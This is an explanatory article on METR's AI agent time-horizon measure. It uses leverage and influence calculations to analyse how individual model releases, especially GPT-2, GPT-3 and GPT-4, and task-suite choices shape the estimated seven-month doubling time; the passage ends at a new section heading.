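# How individual model releases shape the estimated doubling time of AI agent time horizons

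## From task results to a doubling time

The 50% time horizon of an AI model is the length of task it has an estimated 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the horizon of the best available models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from a few seconds to about an hour. That doubling time comes from the slope of a line fitted to about a dozen points, one for each leading model, and METR has revised it several times as new models came out.

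A time horizon measures how hard a task is, and a model that completes a two-hour task usually needs much less than two hours. A model also does not have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed every attempt on about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. A January 2026 note on the method's limits, by one of the original paper's main authors, put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software and research (METR, 2026).

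### The tasks and their lengths

The original suite held 170 tasks from three collections. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) supplied 66 single-step tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take from about one minute (looking up a fact on Wikipedia) to around 30 hours. RE-Bench added seven machine-learning research problems, and METR set the length of each at eight hours. METR wrote the SWAA tasks because even the shortest HCAST tasks were too long to measure models from before 2023. Few tasks take between 15 seconds and 4 minutes, since most SWAA tasks take 2 to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes.

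For most of the longer tasks, METR paid professionals to do the work, timed them, and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. Human times for the same task vary widely and are roughly log-normal, so one very slow attempt would distort an ordinary average. Where METR had no successful timed attempt, its staff estimated how long the task would take a person.

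### Stage one: a horizon for each model

METR runs each model as an agent, inside a program that lets it execute code and shell commands over many steps. The model attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results of that one model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The fit estimates h and β. The parameter h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. The parameter β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Because the suite groups similar tasks into families, each task in a family of n gets a weight of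 1/√n, so a family of sixteen counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Kwa and colleagues estimate that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the model should succeed four times in five. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β). Since 15 minutes is about a quarter of 59, β must be close to 1 (with natural logarithms), and the formula for the chance of success simplifies to approximately h/(h + t). By this formula, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task, 50% for a 59-minute task, 20% for a four-hour task and 11% for an eight-hour task.

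The whole curve determines h, so even results on tasks much shorter or longer than h affect it. In a March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) took the results of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. This lowered the estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few actual failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it then crosses 50% at a longer task length. Among the models METR checked, only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial drop, because its horizon was closest to the upper end of the task suite, where there are few long tasks to constrain the curve.

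### Stage two: a line through the horizons

METR fits the trend only to frontier releases, which are models it counts as state of the art when they came out. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had a horizon of 18.5 minutes in December 2024, when the leading model's was 41 minutes, so the fit excludes it. The table lists the eleven releases from 2019 to February 2025 that raised the record. The dates and horizons come from METR's data for the original suite, as the web page *AI Doubling Rate* reproduces them. The last column shows how many doublings each horizon is above GPT-2's.

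| Release | Date | 50% time horizon | Doublings above GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 2.4 seconds | 0 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 28 May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 36.3 seconds | 3.9 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 7.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 9.2 minutes | 7.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 18.7 minutes | 8.9 |
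| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 22.0 minutes | 9.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 22 October 2024 | 29.6 minutes | 9.5 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 41.1 minutes | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 56.1 minutes | 10.5 |

The Claude models are Anthropic's and the rest are OpenAI's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an estimated time horizon of 56 minutes here and 59 minutes in the paper, a difference of less than a tenth of a doubling.

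The second stage is an ordinary least squares regression of the logarithm of the horizon on the release date. It finds the line

log₂(h) = a + b × date

for which the squared vertical distances between the points and the line add up to the smallest total. A straight line on a logarithmic scale is exponential growth on an ordinary one. With logarithms to base 2 and dates in years, the slope b is the number of doublings per year, and the doubling time is 1/b. The eleven releases in the table give a slope of 1.72 doublings a year. Dividing 365 days by 1.72 gives 212 days, the figure in the March 2025 paper. The fitted line stands at about 1.8 seconds on the day of GPT-2's release and about 41 minutes on the day of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so both models did somewhat better than the trend.

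This least-squares regression gives each release one point of equal weight, even though stage one may have estimated one model's horizon precisely and left another's uncertain by a factor of two or more.

Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential because it fits closely, accounting for at least 96% of the variance in log horizon, depending on the data and method. Linear and hyperbolic curves both fit the horizon poorly. They decided against curves with more parameters because, with eleven points, these would probably fit noise.

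Critics have asked how much of the straight line comes from the method. The online essay *How to game the METR plot* argues that the steady doubling "pops out almost tautologically" from the logistic assumption, because a new model that solves even one more task will almost certainly land on the trend. This is partly right. When task lengths are spread fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale, the log of the horizon moves roughly in step with the overall share of tasks solved, so an exponential trend amounts to a steady yearly gain in that share. But the size of that gain comes from the data, so if models had stalled for two years, the estimated horizons would have shown it.

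A doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale. Stage one assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the log of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and allowed a nonlinear relation, using 26 models and the 228 tasks of METR's later suite. Difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear in log time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both count as 3.3 doublings. Six of the eleven releases in the table, from GPT-4 to the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have horizons in the flat range. Some of the rise over those nineteen months may reflect the scale more than improvement in the models, though Fithian's result comes from a somewhat different set of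 tasks.

### The successive estimates

METR has published three headline figures for the doubling time from 2019 onward. The March 2025 paper gave 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days obtained by resampling. A revised version gave 207 days. The revision added one frontier release, OpenAI's o3 of April 2025, whose horizon of about an hour and a half was nearly twice what the earlier trend line predicted for its date.

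In January 2026 METR reported a doubling time of 196 days, down from 207. It had continued to measure new models through 2025, up to Claude Opus 4.5 in November, which had a horizon of 4.8 hours on the original tasks. It had also replaced the original suite, TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1, which has 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on TH1.1, so it combined their TH1 horizons with the TH1.1 horizons of later models, and this hybrid trend gave a doubling time of 196.5 days. The doubling time on TH1 alone was already 195.8 days, so the drop must come mainly from the extra releases.

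All three estimates predate a correction to stage one. Until 3 March 2026, METR's code included a penalty on large values of β, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. According to METR's March post, the penalty tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. This makes the trend line steeper and the estimated doubling time slightly too short. The effect on the three figures is probably small, because the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of one doubling, while the line from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 covers almost thirteen doublings.

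These are past estimates. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newer evidence on public models in November and concluded that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

The January 2026 note for METR treats the long-run slope as more important, and more secure, than any one model's horizon. According to the note, the slope comes out much the same whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. The dates in the table give some reason to doubt that the slope is so secure. The first three releases are spread over more than three years, with no others near them, while the last six fall within ten months. GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone, without the nine releases between them, give a doubling time of 211 days, almost exactly the published figure. The question is which of these releases determine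 the slope.

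## How far one release can move the slope

Each release counts once in the regression, but some releases affect the slope far more than others. Leverage measures how much a release can move the fitted line, and it depends on the release's date, not on the horizon METR measured for it. Influence is how much the slope changes when the release is dropped, which depends on both its leverage and its distance from the line. GPT-3 has the second-highest leverage in the March 2025 fit, yet dropping it changes the doubling time by less than a day.

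### The slope as a weighted sum

Let xᵢ be the release date of model i, yᵢ the base-2 logarithm of its horizon, and x̄ the average release date. The least-squares slope is

b = Σ (xᵢ − x̄) yᵢ / Sxx, where Sxx = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The slope is a weighted sum of the log horizons, with each release weighted by (xᵢ − x̄)/Sxx. Sxx is the sum of the squared distances from the average date, x̄, so it measures how widely the releases are spread in time. Releases before the average date have negative weights and later ones have positive weights. A model released exactly on the average date has a weight of zero, so an error in its horizon would raise or lower the whole line without tilting it.

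Because yᵢ is a base-2 logarithm, it is too large by exactly 1 if METR's estimate of a release's horizon is twice the true value. The slope is then off by that release's weight.

The formula for leverage, with n releases in the fit, is

Lᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)²/Sxx

A release's leverage is the fraction of any change in yᵢ that shows up in the fitted line at that release's date. If a release has a leverage of 0.54, doubling its horizon raises the line at its date by 0.54 of a doubling. The leverages in a straight-line fit add to 2 because the line has two parameters. Since horizons do not appear in the formula, anyone can work out a model's leverage before METR has tested it.

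The slope without release i is

b₍₋ᵢ₎ = b − (xᵢ − x̄) eᵢ / (Sxx (1 − Lᵢ))

where eᵢ is the residual, the vertical distance from the line to the point, counted as positive when the point is above. The residual of a high-leverage release is misleadingly small, because the release has already drawn the line towards itself. Dividing by 1 − Lᵢ corrects for this and gives the distance from the line that the other releases would produce on their own. Dropping a release has the same effect on the slope as moving it onto that other line, so the change in slope is this distance multiplied by the weight.

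### The March 2025 fit, release by release

The table below applies these formulas to the eleven releases from 2019 to February 2025. The figures are a new calculation, not METR's, from the dates and horizons in *AI Doubling Rate*. The average release date is 20 May 2023, and Sxx is 40.1 when dates are in years. With all eleven releases included, the doubling time is 212 days.

| Release | Years from average date | Share of Sxx | Leverage | Residual (doublings) | Doubling time without it (days) | Doubling time if its horizon were doubled / halved (days) |
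|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −4.26 | 45% | 0.54 | +0.38 | 202 | 226 / 200 |
| GPT-3 | −2.98 | 22% | 0.31 | +0.06 | 211 | 222 / 203 |
| GPT-3.5 | −1.18 | 3% | 0.13 | −1.00 | 216 | 216 / 209 |
| GPT-4 | −0.18 | 0.1% | 0.09 | +0.44 | 212 | 213 / 212 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +0.47 | 0.5% | 0.10 | −0.02 | 212 | 211 / 214 |
| GPT-4o | +0.98 | 2% | 0.12 | −0.79 | 210 | 209 / 215 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +1.09 | 3% | 0.12 | +0.05 | 212 | 209 / 216 |
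| o1-preview | +1.32 | 4% | 0.13 | −0.11 | 212 | 208 / 216 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | +1.43 | 5% | 0.14 | +0.13 | 213 | 208 / 217 |
| o1 | +1.55 | 6% | 0.15 | +0.39 | 214 | 208 / 217 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +1.77 | 8% | 0.17 | +0.46 | 215 | 207 / 218 |

GPT-2 and GPT-3 together account for two thirds of Sxx. Eight of the eleven releases came out in 2023 or later, which pulls the average date later and leaves the two oldest models far from it. GPT-2 came out 4.26 years before the average date, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest, came out only 1.77 years after it.

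For GPT-2 the weight is −4.26/40.1, or about −0.106. If its horizon were 4.8 seconds instead of 2.4, the slope would fall from 1.72 doublings a year to 1.61, and the doubling time would rise by 14 days. If its horizon were 1.2 seconds, the slope would rise to 1.83 and the doubling time would fall by 12 days. The two changes in doubling time differ because the doubling time is one divided by the slope. A twofold error in the horizon moves the doubling time by about 5 days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by about half a day for GPT-4. Even a tenfold error for GPT-4 would change the long-run doubling time by only about two days.

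A twofold error in a model's estimated time horizon is plausible. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the uncertainty from the choice of tasks at "often a factor of 2 in both directions". METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimate for GPT-4 Turbo fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 when METR moved to its larger task suite.

Dropping any single release leaves the estimated doubling time between 202 and 216 days. This range is much narrower than the published 95% interval of 171 to 249 days, so the seven-month figure does not depend on any one model.

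### The same releases from 2023 onward

The picture changes if the fit starts in 2023. Eight of the eleven releases remain, their average date is 7 June 2024, and GPT-4 is now the earliest point. The doubling time for these eight is 210 days, almost the same as before. (METR's published figures for 2023 onward are shorter, mainly because they include later models.)

| Release | Years from average date | Share of Sxx | Leverage | Residual (doublings) | Doubling time without it (days) | Doubling time if its horizon were doubled / halved (days) |
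|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −1.24 | 54% | 0.66 | +0.40 | 162 | 279 / 168 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.59 | 12% | 0.25 | −0.07 | 212 | 238 / 187 |
| GPT-4o | −0.07 | 0.2% | 0.13 | −0.86 | 212 | 212 / 207 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.04 | 0.04% | 0.13 | −0.02 | 209 | 208 / 211 |
| o1-preview | +0.27 | 2% | 0.15 | −0.19 | 207 | 199 / 221 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | +0.38 | 5% | 0.17 | +0.05 | 210 | 195 / 227 |
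| o1 | +0.50 | 9% | 0.21 | +0.31 | 218 | 190 / 233 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.72 | 18% | 0.31 | +0.38 | 227 | 183 / 245 |

GPT-4 had the least leverage of any release in the longer fit and has by far the most in this one, although its date and horizon are the same in both. A twofold error in its horizon would now change the slope by 25%. The doubling time would be 279 days if METR had measured 10.8 minutes instead of 5.4, and 168 days if it had measured 2.7 minutes.

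Dropping GPT-4 gives an estimated doubling time of 162 days. GPT-4's leverage of 0.66 pulls the fitted line most of the way toward it, which keeps its residual down to 0.40. A line fitted to the other seven releases and extended back to March 2023 would predict a horizon of about 2.4 minutes, less than half of what METR measured.

Extrapolating the trend makes these differences large. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of the March 2025 paper, estimates when AI will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Reaching that horizon from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes takes about seven and a half doublings. Doubling GPT-2's horizon in the 2019 fit would delay the date by three and a half months. Doubling GPT-4's horizon in the 2023 fit would delay it by 17 months, and halving it would bring the date forward by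 ten months.

### Why a release on the line still matters

GPT-3 has a leverage of 0.31 in the 2019 fit, but dropping it barely changes the slope because it sits only 0.06 of a doubling above the line. It is still good evidence that the slope is right, because it is far from the average date and fits the trend of the other releases. Without it, the slope is less certain.

The standard error of the slope, the usual measure of its uncertainty, is s/√Sxx, where s is the typical scatter of the releases around the line and Sxx is the sum of the squared differences between each release date and the mean release date. Dropping GPT-3 cuts Sxx by 24% and raises the standard error from 4.7% of the slope to 5.7%. Dropping GPT-2 cuts Sxx by half.

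Starting the fit in 2023 cuts Sxx much further, from 40.1 to 2.8, a factor of 14. The releases scatter around both lines by about half a doubling, and the two fits give nearly the same doubling time, 210 and 212 days. But the standard error of the 2023 fit is 15% of its slope, more than three times as large as in the longer fit. Most of that difference comes from leaving out three old models, two of them released far from the average date.

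METR met this problem early, when Kwa and colleagues first fitted a trend to models from 2023 and 2024 using only the longer tasks. Only two of those models were from 2023, and the error bars were very wide. When they used only the 2024 models, the estimated doubling time fell to about three months. They then used the SWAA tasks to add GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which gave the fit a much larger Sxx.

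### Errors that several releases share

The twofold errors in the tables each affect one release, but in practice many errors affect several models together. Kwa and colleagues point out that tasks of the same human length vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a suite that happens to contain easy tasks lengthens every model's estimated horizon. They therefore trust the slope more than any single horizon. If METR overestimated all the horizons by the same factor, the slope would not change, because the weights in the slope formula add up to zero.

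That protection is weaker for the 2019 fit than it might seem. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 succeeded almost entirely on SWAA tasks, while the later models' horizons depend mostly on HCAST and RE-Bench. An unusually easy set of long tasks would therefore lengthen the later horizons and leave the early ones nearly unchanged. If METR had overestimated all eight horizons from GPT-4 on by a factor of two, the true doubling time from 2019 would be 242 days instead of 212. If it had underestimated them all by the same factor, the true doubling time would be 189 days. Either error would shift the doubling time more than a twofold error in GPT-2's horizon alone.

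The same shared error doesn't change the slope of the 2023 fit, because it shifts all eight releases equally. A mistake about one model changes the slope much more in a short window, but a short window avoids comparing models that METR measured on different kinds of task. Real errors probably fall between a mistake about one model and an error shared by all of them. When METR changed its task suite, its estimates for the two GPT-4 models fell and those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose, which made the line steeper.

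### Dropping more than one release

Dropping releases one at a time can hide how much a group of them matters. The doubling time from 2019 is 202 days without GPT-2 and 211 without GPT-3. With both dropped it is 181 days, a much bigger change than you would expect from the two separate results. Either model, if kept, anchors the early end of the line. With both gone, GPT-3.5 becomes the earliest point, and the line gets steeper because its horizon of 36 seconds is only half what the 2019 trend predicts for its date. Dropping GPT-3.5 as well brings the doubling time back to 210 days.

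The early models as a group affect the estimated doubling time more than they appear to in the first table, and the estimate depends on exactly where the series begins. Moving the start from March 2022 to March 2023 removes one release and lengthens the doubling time by 29 days.

An online post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, tested how dropping several releases at once affects whether the trend bends, rather than how steep it is. It compared a straight line with a line made of two straight pieces, using only models that were state of the art at release. It scored both lines with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. It then refitted both lines a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the points. The post concluded that the bent line fits METR's data better.

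The date of the bend was less stable. According to figures in the comments, it fell between late February and early May 2024 in the middle half of the trials, but in 5% of them it moved back to the start of 2023 or earlier. Random removal is also a weak test of the early end of the data, because removing a fifth of the points drops both GPT-2 and GPT-3 in only a few percent of trials.

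## GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 at the early end

METR added GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because its first trend, fitted to nine frontier and near-frontier models from 2023 and 2024, was too uncertain to extrapolate. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of those nine models doubled about every six months, compared with about every three months for the 2024 models alone. A horizon of one working month would come 3.7 years after Claude 3.7 Sonnet if horizons doubled every six months, and 1.9 years after it if they doubled every three.

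Older models could narrow that range, but METR could not measure them with its existing tasks. GPT-3 failed every HCAST task, and GPT-3.5 succeeded about 1% of the time. When a model fails every task, the logistic fit has no best value for the horizon h, because a shorter horizon always makes the failures more likely. SWAA reduced the shortest task length from one minute to under two seconds, so that the old models would pass some tasks and fail others.

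### What SWAA measures

Of the five families of SWAA tasks, three consist of small decisions that come up in software work, one is code completion and one is mathematics. Kwa and colleagues wanted steps that also occur inside their longer tasks, so METR did not use an existing easy benchmark such as GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. In its January 2026 note, METR concedes that SWAA is lower in quality than GSM8K.

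METR wrote every SWAA task before seeing any model attempt it, and developed the prompt on a separate set of tasks. This mattered because METR already had a slope for 2023 and 2024, and its staff could have unintentionally moved the early points towards the existing line by adjusting the tasks after seeing the results.

The human times for SWAA tasks are less comparable with those for longer tasks. METR employees did the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. Their times exclude any effort to understand the surrounding project. For HCAST, METR timed outside professionals who came to each task with little context, and their times include the effort of becoming familiar with it. If the SWAA times are too short by comparison, the early horizons are also too short, which makes the trend line too steep and the estimated doubling time too short.

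Kwa and colleagues found this kind of error in another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes from open-source software. Its time estimates assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Four fixes estimated at under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On SWE-bench Verified, the 2024 models' horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the underestimated short tasks explain much of the gap.

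The same error in SWAA would have a smaller effect, because the 2019 fit covers a much longer period. Doubling all three early horizons lengthens the doubling time by 30 days, or about 14%, as does halving all the later ones. METR argues in its January note that even timing errors that grow with task length would not change the doubling time much, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000.

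### How well METR could measure each model

The table shows the results behind each early horizon, with GPT-4 for comparison.

| Release | Model METR ran | Success on SWAA | Success on HCAST | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 40% | not run, counted as 0% | 2.4 seconds |
| GPT-3 | davinci-002 | 65% | 0% | 8.9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 95% | 1% | 36.3 seconds |
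| GPT-4 | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 98% | 23% | 5.4 minutes |

Of the three older models, GPT-3 has the best-supported horizon, at 8.9 seconds, because many SWAA tasks are shorter than that and many are longer. GPT-2's horizon is near the bottom of the SWAA range, with few tasks below it.

GPT-2 can't take in enough text at once to work with METR's agent program, so METR never ran it on HCAST or RE-Bench and counted all those tasks as failures. If GPT-2 would have passed a few of them, its estimated horizon is too short. Kwa and colleagues consider the zeros reasonable because the far more capable davinci-002 also scored zero, and they report that leaving the zeros out has a negligible effect on all their results. The formula would also suggest a small effect. If GPT-2's success curve were as steep as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, a horizon of 2.4 seconds would imply only a 1% chance of success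 on a four-minute task, so recording a failure there adds almost no information.

Guessing causes an error in the other direction. Some SWAA questions offer four answers, so random guessing gets about a quarter of them right. METR's logistic curve does not account for this. Lucky guesses lengthen the early horizons, which makes the trend line shallower and the estimated doubling time longer. Kwa and colleagues report that this affects only GPT-2 and GPT-3 and does not meaningfully change their results.

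A rough upper estimate of the effect assumes that every SWAA question had four options and that models guessed at random when they could not work out the answer. Correcting for lucky guesses would then lower GPT-2's success rate from 40% to 20%, GPT-3's to 53%, and GPT-3.5's from 95% to 93%. On a curve as steep as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, these corrections would cut GPT-2's horizon to about 0.9 seconds and GPT-3's to about 5.5 seconds, and the doubling time would fall from 212 days to 190. The real effect should be smaller, because code completion questions do not come with a list of options to guess from.

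OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR measured davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct instead and plotted them at the originals' release dates. OpenAI advertises these substitutes as performing equally well, but METR could not check this on its own tasks. If the substitutes are better than the originals, the horizons plotted for 2020 and 2022 are too high and the published doubling time is too long. If both substitutes had twice the horizon of the originals, the corrected doubling time would be 200 days.

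In its January note, METR argues that this kind of uncertainty hardly matters, because the slope is "pretty similar" whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. With the eleven releases of the March 2025 fit, 0.5 seconds gives a doubling time of 186 days and 3 seconds gives 217. Both figures fit METR's description of the long-run trend as one doubling every six to seven months, but the dates they predict for a one-month horizon are more than seven months apart.

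### The gap between short and long tasks

GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds falls in the gap between SWAA and HCAST, where METR has almost no tasks. The model passed nearly all the SWAA tasks and failed nearly all the HCAST tasks. Its success rate must cross 50% somewhere in the gap, but the data barely constrain where, so the horizon estimate depends on the shape of the logistic curve. Moving the horizon from 15 seconds, at the bottom of the gap, to 4 minutes, at the top, would raise the long-run doubling time from 208 days to 223. This sixteenfold change has a small effect because GPT-3.5's release date is close to the average.

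The gap creates a more general problem because it also separates two kinds of task. Kwa and colleagues note that success rates drop sharply at the boundary between SWAA and HCAST. *How to game the METR plot* argues that success appears to decline steadily with the logarithm of task length only on the SWAA tasks, and that the pattern is quite different above one minute. On SWAA a model answers a single question from a simple prompt, while on HCAST it has to choose actions, run commands and recover from mistakes. If these demands make HCAST tasks harder for AI than their length suggests, the horizons from GPT-4 on are too short compared with the early ones, and the true doubling time is shorter than METR's estimate.

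The biggest jump in the series is from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, whose horizon is 3.2 doublings longer although the two models came out only a year apart. Progress looks much slower on SWAA alone, where a line through GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 has a doubling time of 289 days. The 212-day figure for the full period therefore combines slow growth among the early models with a large step between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where the type of task changes. With only three points, and horizons that could each be off by a factor of two, 289 days is not clearly different from 212. Still, the early releases support a seven-month doubling time only in combination with the later ones, and combining them depends on human time being a common scale for both kinds of task.

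### Extending the later trend back to 2019

To test whether the scales match, Kwa and colleagues at METR fitted a line to the horizons of models from 2023 onward, using only HCAST and RE-Bench, and extended it back to 2019. In the first version of their paper, this line had a doubling time of 191 days, compared with 212 days for the fit to all models and all tasks. They concluded that the later trend "retrodicts", or predicts backwards, the longer trend well.

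The agreement is evidence that SWAA did not create the seven-month figure. The 191-day line uses no SWAA tasks and no models from before 2023. If SWAA had placed the early models far too high or too low, adding them should have changed the slope much more.

But the test was easy to pass. The eight-release fit from 2023 onward has a standard error of about 15% of its slope. If the fit without SWAA is about as uncertain, two standard errors around 191 days gives a range of 147 to 273 days, which would include most plausible long-run trends. Both lines are also fitted to the same models from 2023 onward, so they would tend to agree even if the early points were somewhat wrong.

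The agreement then weakened as METR measured new models. The revised paper added o3, and the doubling time became 172 days for the 2023–2025 trend and 207 days for the long-run trend. Kwa and colleagues changed their conclusion to say that the 2023–2025 trend may be faster, though the difference is still within the margin of error. Although o3 is at the late end of both fits, it shortened the doubling time by about 19 days in the short fit and 5 days in the long one.

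By January 2026 the gap was wider still. On the TH1.1 tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models from 2023 onward, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. The hybrid trend from 2019 remained at 196 days, well outside that interval. The 131-day estimate uses the full task suite, including the short tasks, so this comparison does not exactly repeat the earlier test. The last column of the table below extrapolates from GPT-4's measured horizon back to GPT-2's release date at the more recent rate.

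| Estimate | Doubling time from 2023 | Doubling time from 2019 | GPT-2's horizon at the rate from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of the paper | 191 days | 212 days | 1.5 seconds |
| Revised version | 172 days | 207 days | 0.8 seconds |
| January 2026 update | 131 days | 196 days | 0.08 seconds |

METR measured 2.4 seconds. The first rate gives an estimate within a factor of two, which is as close as anyone could expect given the uncertainty in both horizons. The estimate from the latest rate is off by a factor of 30, far more than guessing or the imputed zeros could explain.

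The miss may arise because SWAA puts the early models too high compared with the later ones, or because progress really sped up after 2023, in which case no single line fits the whole period. METR's data cannot easily separate these explanations, because the tasks change at nearly the same point in the series as the possible speed-up. Measures that do not depend on SWAA are more informative. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds a clear acceleration in several metrics around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, which were trained to work through a problem at length before answering. That favours a real change in the trend, although Epoch AI says that few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of releases to test it.

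### Whether the early models belong in the fit

Even if METR measured the early points perfectly, they are open to the objection that GPT-2 and GPT-3 were not agents, while the time horizon is supposed to describe what AI agents can do. Both were base models, trained to continue text and not to follow instructions or use tools. Kwa and colleagues themselves write that tasks of under a minute test knowledge that software engineers need but "do not require agency". On this view, the line first tracks how well models answer short questions and later how well they carry out projects, so a steady rate across both could be a coincidence.

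Transcripts from the paper partly support the objection. In one, davinci-002 receives a reminder to put each command between tags that name the tool, but it writes the tool's name, an arrow and the command instead, a format the agent program does not accept. Its score of zero on HCAST therefore partly reflects trouble with the format. The TH1.1 data omits these models partly because of similar difficulties, since the program would have needed significant changes to run them. METR's results page includes them only in its original series.

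Another argument for leaving out GPT-2 and GPT-3 is that they came out before ChatGPT, when AI companies had far less money and little competition, so there is no obvious reason to expect progress to follow the same trend before and after. Soon after o3's release, a commenter in an online discussion proposed excluding both models and calculated that the remaining releases gave a cleaner trend, with a doubling time of about 130 days. By the same calculation, o3 was basically on the trend, although it had previously looked like a break from it.

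METR's published horizons do not support this. With o3 included, the releases from GPT-3.5 onward have a doubling time of 174 days, and dropping GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as well shortens it only to 147 days. The claim about o3 is partly right. The March 2025 line predicts a horizon of 48 minutes for o3's release date, and the same line fitted without GPT-2 and GPT-3 predicts 59 minutes. METR measured 94 minutes. Leaving out the two oldest models therefore reduces the ratio of measured to predicted horizon from about 1.9 to 1.6, so o3 is still well above the trend. METR's later estimate of 131 days from 2023 onward is close to the commenter's figure, but it comes from a new task suite and from models that did not exist at the time.

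The main argument for keeping the early models is that they widen the range of horizons. In its January note, METR says that the error bars are "super wide" without SWAA. The horizons from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet span 3.4 doublings, so a twofold error at one end is nearly a third of the total rise. Starting from GPT-2 extends the span to 10.5 doublings, which reduces the same error to less than a tenth of the rise. METR accepts that SWAA is crude but argues that a crude estimate is enough over such a wide range, provided the tasks are not badly biased.

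Growth in computing power is also a reason to expect some continuity between the two periods. Kwa and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train the leading models has grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, doubling every six to ten months. GPT-2 could not act as an agent, but it was an early product of the same growth. This makes a shared trend less surprising, though it does not establish that one-step questions and agent tasks measure the same ability.

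Defenders of METR's method also cite the length of the record. A reply to *How to game the METR plot* argues that confidence in current horizons should not depend only on the few long tasks used to test today's models, because the trend goes back six years and other datasets also show exponential growth. A new measurement is easier to believe when it is close to a trend that has held for that long.

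That argument depends on the line predicting new models well, and it predicted them poorly in 2025. Extended to November 2025, the long-run line from March 2025 gives a horizon of about 100 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but METR measured 289 minutes on the original tasks. A line through only the six releases from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from May 2024 or later, gives 293 minutes. That close match is partly luck, since a small change in any of the six horizons would have moved the forecast a long way. METR had set aside its own 2024-only trend as too fragile to extrapolate, which was reasonable with so few points. Still, the long-run line was too low by a factor of almost three, partly because horizons grew slowly across the three early models.

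## GPT-4 in the middle of the series

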